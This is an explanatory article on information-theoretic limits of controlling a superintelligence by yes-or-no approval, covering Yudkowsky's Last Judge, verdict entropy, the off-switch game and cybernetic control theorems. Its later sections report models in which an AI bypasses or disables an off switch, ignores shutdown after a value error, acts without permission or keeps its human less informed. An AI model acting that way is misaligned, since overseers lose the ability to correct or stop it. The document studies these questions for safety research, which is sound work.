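# Information-theoretic limits on steering a superintelligence by yes-or-no approval

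## Steering by approval, and how it is measured in bits

Steering by approval is a way of controlling an AI system in which the system proposes a plan and waits for a human to answer yes or no. If the answer is yes, the system carries out the plan as proposed. If the answer is no, the plan is dropped, and whatever would have happened without it happens instead. The method is appealing because judging a finished proposal looks easier than writing one, and because the system cannot act without permission. It is less clear how much of the future the human decides by answering. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, allows that amount to be measured in bits.

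The AI system is the proposer, and the human's yes or no is the verdict. The default is what happens if the human rejects the plan and nobody proposes anything else. The plan space is the set of all plans the proposer could put forward, and the acceptance set contains those the human would accept if shown them. In the strict form of the protocol, the human sees one plan and cannot amend it, give reasons or ask for another.

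The proposer here is a superintelligence. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, used the word for an intellect of general ability that would far surpass the ablest humans in every kind of thinking that matters. The essay lists making plans and strategies among the things such a system would do extremely well, and persuading and manipulating people in the same sentence. A plan is a description of what the system will do, complete enough for the system to carry it out without further instruction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, described planning in *Optimization* (2008) as hitting a tiny target in a huge search space, and pointed to chess, where legal moves far outnumber winning ones. The human need not meet the plan in its full detail. *Superintelligence 15*, a summary of part of Bostrom's later book, mentions a preview function,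 by which a system that carries out commands, or one that acts on its own initiative, would describe what it is going to do before doing it. (Whether a system that only displays plans is any safer than one that acts is a dispute in its own right.)

### The Last Judge

One early design relies on a veto of this kind. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and should act where those idealized wishes agree. The procedure might run as designed and still produce something dreadful. Yudkowsky was torn over whether the programmers should look at the extrapolated result before setting the system irrevocably in motion, because looking gives the past a veto over the future. Americans of 1800 would have rejected much about the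 America of 2000, including interracial marriage, and Yudkowsky took it as guaranteed that something in a good future would horrify people now.

The compromise in that passage is a Last Judge, whom the programmers pick for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to "peek at the outcome and return one bit of information, 1 or 0". The judge sees the extrapolated outcome itself. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the judge looks at bereft parents in the future world, reads the moral philosophy that justifies their loss, and decides whether to shut the AI down. The judge can only let the system proceed or stop it. As Yudkowsky put it, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The default is a world without the AI, in which humanity is no worse off than before.

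After a refusal, the programmers may try another way of defining humanity's wishes, but Yudkowsky would allow them only about three tries, "equating to 1.6 bits of influence over the future" (the base-2 logarithm of three is about 1.6). He warns against flipping through sixteen solutions in search of a good one, which would be 4 bits by the same calculation. The judge was a tentative part of the plan. Yudkowsky thought that the theory of safe AI might turn out to require one, and that setting it up safely would not be trivial.

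The narrowness is deliberate. In Yudkowsky's view, programmers would be taking over the world if they could edit the outcome, but not if they could only decline to take part. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later exposition of the proposal, describes this as a trade-off between safety and moral hazard. Ancient Greeks who built such a machine and peeked at its answer might be appalled to find no glorious deaths in battle, and overrule it. If they refused to peek, a bug might turn them into paperclips. The page therefore proposes that a single human look and output 1 or 0, with no other information reaching the programmers after a 0. It suggests putting this volunteer in a room with explosives that a 0 would set off. Arbital also describes a second veto, an up-or-down vote on the idealized wishes of everyone, decided by the idealized wishes of the project's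 contributors. A no leads to a vote on a fallback version, and a second no shuts the AI down. This vote has three possible outcomes, which is again 1.6 bits.

The first people to count the bits in a veto wanted the number to be small, because they were trying to limit what a handful of humans could do to the future. Most of the later discussion is about the opposite worry, that a human with only a veto has too little influence over what a superintelligence does.

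A veto can also fail for reasons unrelated to how many bits it carries. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the off switch may not work, that reckless people may remove it, and that a careful team afraid of a worse rival may disable a judge who keeps answering no.

### Entropy and what a verdict reveals

Suppose a town wants a bridge, and the proposer has sixteen plans, one for each combination of four sites and four designs. By default, it proposes each plan with equal probability. The human wants one particular site and doesn't care about the design. The proposer doesn't know which site the human wants and considers all four equally likely.

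A bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. Each such answer halves the possibilities, so singling out one plan among sixteen takes four of them: log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Entropy extends this to possibilities that are not equally likely. It is the average number of bits that someone gains by learning which possibility is the real one:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of possibility i. For the sixteen bridge plans H is 4 bits. If the proposer put forward one favourite plan half the time and spread the other half evenly over the remaining fifteen, H would drop to about 2.95 bits, because an observer could already guess a good deal. The human's wish, one site in four, has an entropy of 2 bits.

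A verdict has only two values, and its entropy depends on a single number, the approval rate p. This is the probability that the human accepts a plan drawn from the proposer's usual distribution. With two possibilities the formula becomes the binary entropy:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy h(p) reaches its maximum of 1 bit when yes and no are equally likely, and is zero when the answer is certain. The human would accept four of the sixteen bridge plans, so p is one quarter and h(p) is 0.81 bits.

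Entropy measures how unpredictable the verdict is. It does not measure how much the verdict has to do with what the human wants. A human who tossed a fair coin over every plan would produce verdicts with a full bit of entropy, and nobody could learn anything about bridges from them. The quantity that separates the two cases is mutual information, which is the uncertainty about one thing minus the uncertainty that remains, on average, after learning another. Verdict information is the mutual information between the human's wish W and the verdict V:

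I(W; V) = H(W) − H(W | V)

Say the proposer puts forward a steel arch at the northern site. Before the verdict, its uncertainty about the wish is 2 bits. One time in four the answer is yes, which leaves no uncertainty. Three times in four the answer is no, which leaves three sites and log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits, so the verdict removes 0.81 bits on average. This equals h(p), as it must when the human never errs, because all of the verdict's unpredictability then comes from the wish. Errors or indifference reduce verdict information below h(p). Verdict information can never exceed h(p), which is at most one bit.

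The LessWrong critique of the Last Judge in effect describes a case where this number is zero. Its judge is an idealized version of a person called Steve, computed by a procedure that rests on a mistaken assumption about what a human mind is. The resulting mind understands everything, including that it does not derive from a human, and this makes it deeply uncomfortable about vetoing anything humans have started. It approves every proposal. The off switch works perfectly, but the approval rate is 1 and h(1) is 0, so the verdict carries no information about what Steve would have wanted.

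### How far an acceptance narrows the plans

Verdict information is about the human's mind. A second family of measures concerns the plans. Before the verdict each of the sixteen bridge plans has probability 1/16. Once the human has accepted one, an observer who knows which site the human wanted, but has not seen the plan, can rule out twelve and give each of the other four a probability of 1/4. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far a distribution has moved. For a new distribution Q and an old one P,

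D(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) log₂ [Q(x) / P(x)]

Each surviving plan has become four times as probable, so the divergence is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. When acceptance only removes the plans outside the acceptance set, the formula reduces to log₂(1/p), a quantity called selection bits. KL divergence also covers shifts that exclude no plans. If the proposer chose the wanted site half the time instead of a quarter of the time, the divergence would be about 0.21 bits. The order of the two distributions matters. In the reverse direction, from the four plans to the original sixteen, the divergence is infinite because the original distribution allows plans that the new one excludes.

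The result depends heavily on how often the proposer already chose the wanted site. If it had already been placing nine in ten of its proposals there, p would be 0.9, and an acceptance would provide only 0.15 selection bits, even though the town would get the same bridge.

Yudkowsky's optimization power replaces the second distribution with a preference ranking. *Optimization* calculates it by counting the possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, dividing by the number of all possible outcomes, and taking the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal. The second-best of sixteen bridges scores log₂(16/2), or 3 bits. A process with 20 bits of optimization power can hit a one-in-a-million target. *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky's follow-up a month later, adds that the number is relative to a prior measure of how things would have turned out without an optimizer, and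 that nobody can calculate it exactly for most real problems. For cases where the strength of the optimizer's preference for each outcome is known, the essay extends the idea from outcomes to plans, measuring how improbably good a plan is among all possible plans.

The human ranks the four plans at the wanted site equal first, so any of them scores 2 bits, the same as the selection bits. Suppose the proposer has preferences too, and its favourite of all sixteen plans is the steel arch at the northern site. If the human wants the northern site and says yes to this plan, the bridge scores 2 bits by the human's ranking and 4 by the proposer's. The score measures how well an outcome fits a ranking, but not who brought about the fit, which is most of what matters to a human trying to steer a superintelligence.

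Optimization power also does not depend on how much is at stake. In an example from *Measuring Optimization Power*, a single switch decides whether the world survives, and forcing it into the right position counts as one bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review, objects that rank alone leaves out too much, because coming second out of three should count for more when second is nearly as good as first than when it is barely better than last. The review proposes measuring the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, with the worst outcome's utility set to zero. This measure also fails, since adding one imaginary catastrophe with zero probability can make the score arbitrarily low. The review leaves the problem open. The ranking version is adequate for counting plans, as long as nobody treats the count as a measure of value.

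### Three quantities under one name

A human's "bits of control" may refer to any of three quantities. Verdict information is how much the answer reveals about the human's wishes, and selection bits measure how far acceptance narrows the set of plans. Empowerment measures how many different outcomes the human can bring about, and is defined as the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to future states of the world. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, note that in a deterministic setting it equals log₂ of the number of distinguishable courses of events. A human who can approve or reject a single bridge plan can bring about either that bridge or the default outcome, so empowerment is 1 bit if the two differ.

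The three differ more as the human accepts a smaller share of plans. The table assumes that the human never errs and that the proposer does not know which plans are acceptable.

| Plans the human would accept, out of 16 | Verdict information (bits) | Selection bits after a yes | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 2 | 1 |
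| 1 | 0.34 | 4 | 1 |

The measures agree only in the middle row. A human who would accept a single plan gets 4 selection bits from a yes, but a yes comes one time in sixteen, so the average verdict carries little information. A human who accepts everything still has one bit of empowerment, because they could refuse.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study the first and third of these in a more general setting, where a human with a hidden goal acts over several steps alongside a robot. They define goal revelation as the mutual information between the goal and the course of events, and prove that it can never exceed empowerment, which fits the table. They also prove that neither quantity guarantees that the human gets what they want. If the wires in the town hall were crossed, so that yes cancelled the bridge and no built it, an observer who knew about the wiring would still learn 0.81 bits about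 the human's wishes, but the human would get a bridge only where they did not want one. Similarly, giving the human a free choice among 1,024 colours of paint would raise empowerment by 10 bits without helping to get the bridge built at the right site.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a measure of attainment based on the probability that the human would reach each of a range of possible goals if they pursued it. They show that high attainment guarantees high revelation and high empowerment, but the reverse does not hold. The measures also differ outside contrived cases. In their simulations of random one-step environments, the three scores were correlated but agreed on which state was best for the human only about half the time.

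### The one-bit argument

The simplest argument against steering by approval is that a verdict carries far less information than a plan. A verdict has two values, so it conveys at most one bit. A single page of 3,000 characters, stored at eight bits each, takes 24,000 bits, and a plan for anything that would call for a superintelligence is likely to run to many pages. If the human supplies one bit of that page and the proposer supplies the other 23,999, the proposer has determined nearly all of the outcome and the human has only approved it. Even in the example of the sixteen bridges, where it takes four bits to single out a plan, the human contributes at most one.

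The one-bit limit is a theorem, and it holds no matter how wise the human is or how long they study the plan. Yudkowsky's figure of 1.6 bits for three tries comes from similar arithmetic, in which influence is the logarithm of the number of options.

The problem is the step from information to steering. The ceiling applies to the information in the human's verdicts, while the 24,000 bits are what it takes to single out one plan, including details the human may not care about, as the town does not care about the design of its bridge. The conclusion is about something else, how far the human determines what happens. The bridge example already strains the inference, because the verdict carries 0.81 bits, yet a yes narrows sixteen plans to four, a reduction of 2 bits. Either the human is not responsible for part of that narrowing, or one bit of information can give more than one bit of control.

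## What a single yes or no can change

Suppose the proposer puts forward plan x with probability q(x), and the human, on seeing x, says yes with probability a(x). Under the strict protocol, with one plan and one answer, the chance that the proposer carries out x is

q(x) × a(x)

No probability exceeds 1, so this product is never larger than q(x). A veto can therefore only lower a plan's probability or leave it unchanged, and any probability removed from the plans goes to the default. The products for all the plans add up to the approval rate p, so the default gets the remaining 1 − p.

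In the town with sixteen possible bridges, a proposer that picks at random and needs no approval builds each one with probability 1/16. If a human who wants the northern site must approve the plan, the probability of each of the twelve bridges elsewhere falls to zero. The four northern bridges stay at 1/16 each, and the chance of no bridge rises from zero to 3/4. The chance of a northern bridge is still 1/4, because a yes narrows sixteen plans to four without making northern proposals more common.

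This result holds if the proposer would put forward the same plans with or without a veto, but a proposer that anticipates the answer may choose differently. The result also depends on there being only one round. If the human could reject a plan and ask for another, some of the probability lost to the veto would go to the remaining plans.

A human who can only say yes or no can still change a great deal. Someone who would accept one plan in 1,024 replaces the proposed plan with the default 1,023 times out of 1,024. Whether this strictness is good depends on the default. Yudkowsky's Last Judge could refuse with little harm, since the world would be no worse off than before. If the plans are treatments for an epidemic and the default is no treatment, the same strictness would be disastrous because it would almost always leave the epidemic untreated.

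### A rare yes and an average verdict

Two figures describe how many bits a verdict provides, and they can differ by a factor of hundreds. A yes provides the selection bits, log₂(1/p), which have no ceiling because p can be as small as one likes. A no leaves the rejected plans, which had probability 1 − p, and narrows the possibilities by log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits. Weighting each answer by how often it comes gives

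p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) = h(p)

which is the binary entropy, with its ceiling of one bit.

The two figures are both 1 bit if the human accepts half of all plans. If the human accepts one plan in 1,024, a yes provides 10 bits and a no provides 0.0014, for an average of about 0.011 bits. Suppose 1,024 towns each have one proposal and an equally strict human. About one town gets a yes, which provides 10 bits. The other 1,023 get a no, and their answers provide about 1.4 bits in total. Anyone who studied only the town that got a yes would conclude that approval is a powerful filter, which is true for that town but not for the towns on average.

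A guessing game in *Using Information Entropy To Make Choices / Choose Experiments* (2025) works the same way. A submarine is hidden in one cell of a four-by-four grid. A hit on the first shot reveals all 4 bits of its position, while a miss rules out one of the 16 cells and gives only 0.09 bits.

A stricter standard therefore makes each yes narrow the possibilities more, but it also makes yeses rarer. The average contribution of yeses is p log₂(1/p), where p is the share of plans the human accepts, and it peaks at about 0.53 bits when p is around 37%. If the human is stricter than that, each yes provides more information, but yeses are so much rarer that their average contribution falls.

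### What a verdict is worth

These figures don't depend on what the plans would do to anyone. Alan Washburn, an operations researcher at the Naval Postgraduate School, illustrated the problem in *Bits, Bangs, or Bucks?* with a commander deciding whether to shoot at a tank that has a 90% chance of being an enemy's and a 10% chance of being friendly. The tank's serial number is equally likely to be odd or even. Learning whether it is odd or even would provide a full bit, while learning whose tank it is would provide only 0.469 bits, but any commander would rather know whose tank it is.

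The value of a verdict depends on what the plan is worth to the human and what would have happened without the verdict. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out a simple model that specifies both. A robot is considering one action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human what it intends and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off. The action is worth U to the human, and only the human knows U. Switching off is worth 0. Waiting amounts to steering by approval with a single plan, and the default is that the robot is switched off.

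Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action of value U. The expected value of waiting is then E[π(U)U], where E means the average over everything the robot thinks U might be. A perfect judge allows the action when U is zero or more and stops it otherwise, which gives

E[max(U, 0)]

Without a verdict, the robot does best by acting if the average of U is positive and switching off if it is negative. This gives an expected value of max(E[U], 0), which is never more than the expected value with a perfect judge, and is strictly less whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this is exactly analogous to the standard theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected result of someone who uses it rationally.

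If a plan is worth +1 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01, the expected result of letting it go ahead unexamined is 0.99 − 10, or −9.01. A perfect judge lets the good version through and stops the bad one, which raises the expected result to +0.99. The verdict is yes 99 times in 100, so it carries only 0.08 bits, yet it improves the expected result by 10. If the possible loss were a million instead of a thousand, the verdict would still carry 0.08 bits but would improve the expected result by 10,000.

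By contrast, the verdict on a plan that is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 carries a full bit, more than twelve times as much, and raises the expected result from 0 to 0.5. A perfect verdict on a plan whose value follows a bell curve centred on zero also carries exactly 1 bit, but it is worth about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the plan's value. Doubling the stakes therefore doubles what the verdict is worth without changing the number of bits.

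The figure of 10 assumes a reckless proposer that would otherwise go ahead with the plan, so all of the verdict's value comes from the rare no that prevents a catastrophe. A cautious proposer that worked out the average of −9.01 would drop the plan, with a result of 0. The verdict is then worth only 0.99, all of it from the common yes that lets the plan proceed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the verdict with the best the robot could do unaided, so their measure gives the smaller figure. The larger figure is more relevant for a human who doubts that a superintelligence would hold back.

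### When the number of bits does limit the value

In *Search as Computation Allocation*, Tuisov (2026) proves that ranking observations by information can favor one worth an arbitrarily small fraction of another's value. The proof has the same structure as the tank example. It uses a fair coin, where a wrong guess loses a small amount ε, and a biased coin, where a wrong guess loses 1 and heads has probability r, below one half. Learning how the fair coin landed always provides more bits, but its value is only ε/(2r) times that of learning how the biased coin landed. With r at 0.1, as for the tank, and ε at 0.002, the more informative observation has 1% of the other's value.

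Tuisov shows that information and value are equal in one kind of task, where a forecaster states probabilities and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A verdict of 0.08 bits lowers the forecaster's average penalty by exactly 0.08 bits. This task is a good model for predicting what the human will say, but not for protecting the human from a bad plan.

A looser limit, proved by Tuisov, applies more widely. If the worst possible mistake loses L, an observation can improve the expected result by at most L√(I/2), where I is the information in natural units (one bit is about 0.69 of them). For the plan that might lose 1,000, the limit is about 167, far above the 0.99 that the verdict adds for a cautious proposer. Because the limit grows in proportion to L, it is little reason for reassurance or discouragement about a superintelligence whose plans might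 do unlimited harm. It also assumes that, without the observation, the decision-maker would have taken the best action available. Without that assumption, there is no limit. If everyone knows that a plan is worth −1,000 and that the human will refuse it, the verdict carries zero bits, but the veto is worth 1,000 to the human if the proposer would otherwise go ahead.

In that last case the value comes from the power to stop the plan, and there is nothing to learn. Washburn makes the converse point that information is worthless to someone without the power to use it, and recalls a general's worry that soldiers with more information might "just die smarter". A human who could comment on plans but not stop them might give the proposer many bits of advice and still have no effect if it ignored them all.

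In some settings, the number of bits does limit the benefit, whatever the stakes. *The fitness value of information* considers organisms that receive a cue about the coming environment and divide their investment among several body types. It shows that the extra growth from the cue, measured as a logarithm, is at most the information the cue carries. The argument depends on hedging: an organism without the cue can split its investment among the strategies that informed organisms use, in proportion to how often each cue occurs. Some of its investment is then always in the right place, and having the rest elsewhere lowers its logarithmic growth by, on average, at most the entropy of the cue. With 0.08 bits, growth per generation could rise by at most about 6%. Hedging in this way is impossible when a plan either goes ahead in full or not at all.

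Another limit is that a yes-or-no answer can at most double a decision-maker's expected payoff, provided payoffs are never negative. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of information as the largest factor by which it could multiply the expected payoff, over all payoffs that are never negative. In one of its examples, a buyer cannot tell a good used car from a bad one, and a perfect inspection can at most double the buyer's expected payoff. The same reasoning applies to any yes-or-no answer. The informed payoff is the sum of two parts, one from the times the answer is yes and one from the times it is no. A person without the answer could get at least as much as either part by always doing what suits that answer, so the informed payoff is at most twice what they could get unaided.

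This cap depends on where the zero lies, so it is not simply the one-bit limit in another form, even though one bit also doubles the number of possibilities. Adding 1,000 to every payoff in the earlier example makes them all non-negative without changing any decision. The verdict then raises the cautious proposer's expected result from 1,000 to 1,000.99, an improvement of about 0.1%. The human is no better or worse off than under the original numbers, where the result rose from 0 to 0.99 and the ratio was undefined.

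*Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information*, a 2014 paper, instead describes the value of a given amount of information as the best expected result achievable with at most that many bits. For the cautious proposer with the risky plan, this value is 0 with no information, reaches 0.99 at 0.08 bits, and stays there. If the proposer can only go ahead or stop, a thousand pages of human comments can do no better than a yes or no. The comments would become useful if the proposer could also change the plan.

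### A human who makes mistakes

A perfect judge is a generous assumption. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let the human have different error rates for good and bad actions. If the human wrongly refuses a share f of the good plans and wrongly allows a share m of the bad ones, the expected result in the example becomes

0.99(1 − f) − 10m

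With no wrongful refusals, this falls to zero when m reaches 9.9%. A human who misses one disaster in ten does slightly worse than one who refuses everything, but far better than one who approves every plan. Each percentage point of missed disasters does about as much harm as ten points of needless refusals. Experiments are needed to measure how often real people make either mistake.

The table applies the formula to several ways of answering, and gives the information each verdict carries about whether the plan is good.

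| How the human answers | Verdict information (bits) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 0.081 | +0.99 |
| Stops every bad plan and half of the good ones | 0.010 | +0.495 |
| Allows every good plan and a tenth of the bad ones | 0.069 | −0.01 |
| Always says no | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0 | −4.505 |
| Always says yes | 0 | −9.01 |

The lenient human in the third row conveys seven times as much information as the overcautious one in the second, but gets a worse result. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) describes a similar mismatch in a problem with one safe action and one risky one, where changing the noise in a signal can raise the expected result while lowering the mutual information. Neither case contradicts Blackwell's theorem, which guarantees that one source of information is at least as useful as another for every decision if the second is a blurred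 copy of the first. Neither human's verdicts are a blurred copy of the other's. In the last three rows, the answers all carry zero bits, but the results differ by as much as 9 units because the answers still decide what happens.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had used a gentler model of error, in which the human allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how unreliable the human is. Mistakes are common when the stakes are low and become very rare as they rise. With β at 1, the human in the example wrongly refuses the good plan 27% of the time but practically never allows the bad one, and the expected result is still +0.72. The human's approval fails as a safeguard only when β is comparable to the loss. With β at 1,000, the human allows the bad plan 27% of the time, and the expected result is −2.19.

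The argument depends heavily on the assumption that large errors are rare. This suits a person choosing from a menu, who is more likely to notice a terrible dish than a slightly worse one. But a long technical plan can have a fatal flaw that is very hard to see. Wängberg and colleagues also doubted that this error model was natural, and their version allows any pattern of mistakes.

### Whether the AI has a reason to wait

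So far the proposer has waited for the verdict and obeyed it. The off-switch game was meant to explain why a robot might choose to. A robot that wants what the human wants, but is unsure what that is, expects the human's answer to correct its own mistakes. If its belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to wait works out as

σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how steeply the chance of a yes rises with the action's value, U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's answers depend on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty about U. The second is the value the robot would lose if the overrulings happened at random. When the robot is certain of U, the first term is zero, so the robot will bypass a human who might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example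 of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reaches a matching conclusion with a robot that estimates the human's tastes from a list of stated preferences, such as how much butter to put in a risotto. The robot still leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility. But designers cannot simply make a robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value, and it lost more value when it had more actions to choose from. They also note that the human is the robot's only source of information in their model. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult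 that source, and decide for itself.

An incentive that depends on the robot's beliefs fails when those beliefs are wrong in certain ways. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studied a robot that has a 10% chance of a sign error in its picture of what the human values. In half of those cases, the error leads it to a result worth −50, and it ignores the instruction to shut down because it wrongly calculates that shutting down would be a mistake. Those cases alone lower the human's expected result by 2.5, which is more than the human can hope to gain from the rest. When Carey changed the game so that the robot's code forced it to obey the shutdown instruction, the human could get an expected result of +0.9. The benefit disappeared if the robot could find a route that avoided the button. Carey concluded that, unless designers could meet very demanding conditions, the earlier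 theorems were "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds two objections that do not require a programming error. An AI might not value learning, or it might value learning but be unsure that the human's response will teach it what people actually prefer. Both objections concern whether a proposer would voluntarily submit to a veto. If the proposer cannot evade the veto, a perfect verdict is still worth E[max(U, 0)] to the human, whatever the proposer wants.

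### A human who sees less than the AI

The human in the original game knows everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption while keeping the others: the two sides want the same thing, the human reasons perfectly, and asking costs nothing. Their main example concerns an AI assistant that has some code for deleting the human's files. The code is either legacy or modern, and only the AI knows which. The human's operating system is either version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only the human knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these payoffs:

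| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks. A human on version 1.0 expects a payoff of −1 from saying yes and refuses. A human on version 2.0 expects +2 and agrees. The expected payoff over all four cases is +1. A human who could also see the code would approve the +3 and the +5 and refuse the rest, for an expected payoff of +2. Both the less informed and the better informed human say yes half the time, so each one's verdict has one bit of entropy, but the less informed human gets half the expected payoff.

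The less informed human is right in two of the four cases, no more often than a coin flip, and their verdict carries zero bits about whether running the code would be good or bad. Following the verdict is still useful because it yields an average of +1, compared with +0.5 for running the code every time. The human's two correct answers avoid a loss of 5 and allow a gain of 5, while the two wrong ones only miss a gain of 3 and allow a loss of 1.

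Garber and colleagues show that the human and the AI do better if the AI runs legacy code without permission and asks only about modern code than if it always asks. A human who knows this policy can infer from the question that the code is modern, and will then refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The expected payoff rises to +1.75. The human now gets up to one bit of information from the AI's decision to ask, and in exchange gives up the veto over half of the cases.

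At one extreme, the human knows everything the AI knows, and the AI can always wait for the human's verdict without any loss. At the other, the AI knows everything the human knows and never needs to wait, because the verdict would give it no new information. The second result is more worrying when the AI is a superintelligence that has thoroughly learned its user's preferences, although the result assumes that the AI shares the human's goals.

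Between the extremes, giving the human more knowledge can reduce how often the AI asks. In a second version of the example, there are three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two new types of code. When the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the best policy is for the AI to ask every time, with an expected payoff of +1. When the human can see the whole number, the best policy is for the AI to ask about only one type of code, which gives the human fewer chances to say no but raises the expected payoff to +1.33.

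An obvious remedy is for the AI to explain itself before asking. In the first example, the AI could use a one-bit message to report whether the code was legacy or modern, then wait every time, and the human would get the full +2. Garber and colleagues prove that this works whenever the AI can convey everything it has observed. They also construct games in which it can convey only part of that, and allowing it one more possible message takes it from always asking to almost never asking. If the human draws no conclusion from the fact that the AI has asked, extra information can even lower the expected payoff, which gives an AI that shares the human's goals a reason to keep the human less informed.

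## Whether one bit of information can yield more than one bit of control

Suppose everyone in the town with sixteen possible bridges knows that the human wants the northern site, and the only uncertainty is about what will get built. If the proposer picks a plan at random, that uncertainty is 4 bits without a veto. With a veto, the town gets no bridge three times in four, and the uncertainty falls to 1.31 bits. The veto therefore removes 2.69 bits, although the verdict carries only 0.81 bits. These figures include refusals, so the surplus does not come from counting only the cases where the human approved.

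Some well-known theorems seem to rule out getting more than one bit of control from one bit of information. In these theorems, the information a controller has about the thing it controls limits how much uncertainty the controller can remove. If they applied to a veto, the one-bit argument would be close to correct, and a human answering yes or no could barely affect what a superintelligence did.

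### The law of requisite variety

The oldest of these theorems comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) presented control as a game on a table of outcomes. One player picks a row, which stands for a disturbance. The other sees the row and picks a column, which stands for a response. The cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome, and the second player tries to keep the number of distinct outcomes as small as possible.

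Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column. Different disturbances met by the same response then always lead to different outcomes. A player who gives the same response every time lets through as many outcomes as there are disturbances. Two responses can at best halve that number, and three can reduce it to a third. If V is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities, the law is

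V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

or, in Ashby's words, "only variety can destroy variety". One of the book's exercises concerns a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre in ways that take a million bits a day to describe. The general's ten signallers can pass on at most about a seventeenth of that, so the general cannot counter every move.

Ashby also proved a version that uses entropy. In modern notation, with D for the disturbance, R for the response and E for the outcome, it is

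H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D; R)

The response makes the outcome more predictable only to the extent that it depends on the disturbance, so varying it at random does not help.

In steering by approval, the proposed plan is the disturbance and the verdict is the response. The town's table has sixteen rows and two columns. At least eight outcomes (3 bits) should remain according to the first formula, and at least 3.19 bits of uncertainty according to the second. But if the human insists on the northern site, only five outcomes (four bridges and no bridge) and 1.31 bits of uncertainty remain.

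The law fails here because a veto breaks its assumption that the entries within each column all differ. The yes column contains sixteen different bridges, but the no column contains the same entry sixteen times, since every refusal leads to the same default. A human who always says no therefore reduces sixteen possible outcomes to one with a single response. Similarly, the general could make the result of the campaign certain by surrendering immediately, whatever the ten divisions had planned, and would need no signallers.

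Ashby knew that outcomes could repeat within a column, and extended the law to tables in which an outcome can appear up to k times in a column. The minimum variety of outcomes then falls by a further log₂ k. For a veto, k is the number of plans, because vetoing any plan leads to the same default. In the town, this gives a minimum of 4 − 4 − 1, or −1 bit, which sets no limit, since variety cannot be negative. The result is the same for any number of plans, because log₂ k always cancels their variety.

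### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

Two researchers at MIT, Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, did without Ashby's assumption by treating separately what a controller can achieve without observing anything. Let X be the state of a system before the controller acts, C the controller's action, and X′ the state afterwards. Their theorem is

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; C)

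The left side is the uncertainty the controller removes. ΔH_blind is the most any controller could remove without observing the state, starting from the most favorable distribution of states. The last term is the information the action carries about the state. Touchette and Lloyd called feedback control "essentially a zero sum game", in which each bit of information lets the controller remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what is possible without it.

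The information in this theorem is about the system being controlled. For a veto, it is what the verdict reveals about the proposed plan. Verdict information is different because it is what the verdict reveals about the human's wishes. In the town example, both happen to be 0.81 bits.

A simple case reaches the limit exactly. A coin in a box is equally likely to show heads or tails, and the controller can leave it alone or turn it over. Without looking, the controller can't make the result any more predictable, so ΔH_blind is zero. If it looks, it can turn the coin over whenever it shows tails, which uses one bit of information and removes one bit of uncertainty. If it misreads the coin one time in ten, it has 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty.

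Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proved the theorem by considering one action at a time. On all the occasions when the controller takes a particular action c, it does the same thing to every state it meets. A controller that could not see would have the same effect on those states, so their entropy falls by at most ΔH_blind:

H(X′ | c) ≥ H(X | c) − ΔH_blind

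Averaging over all the actions gives

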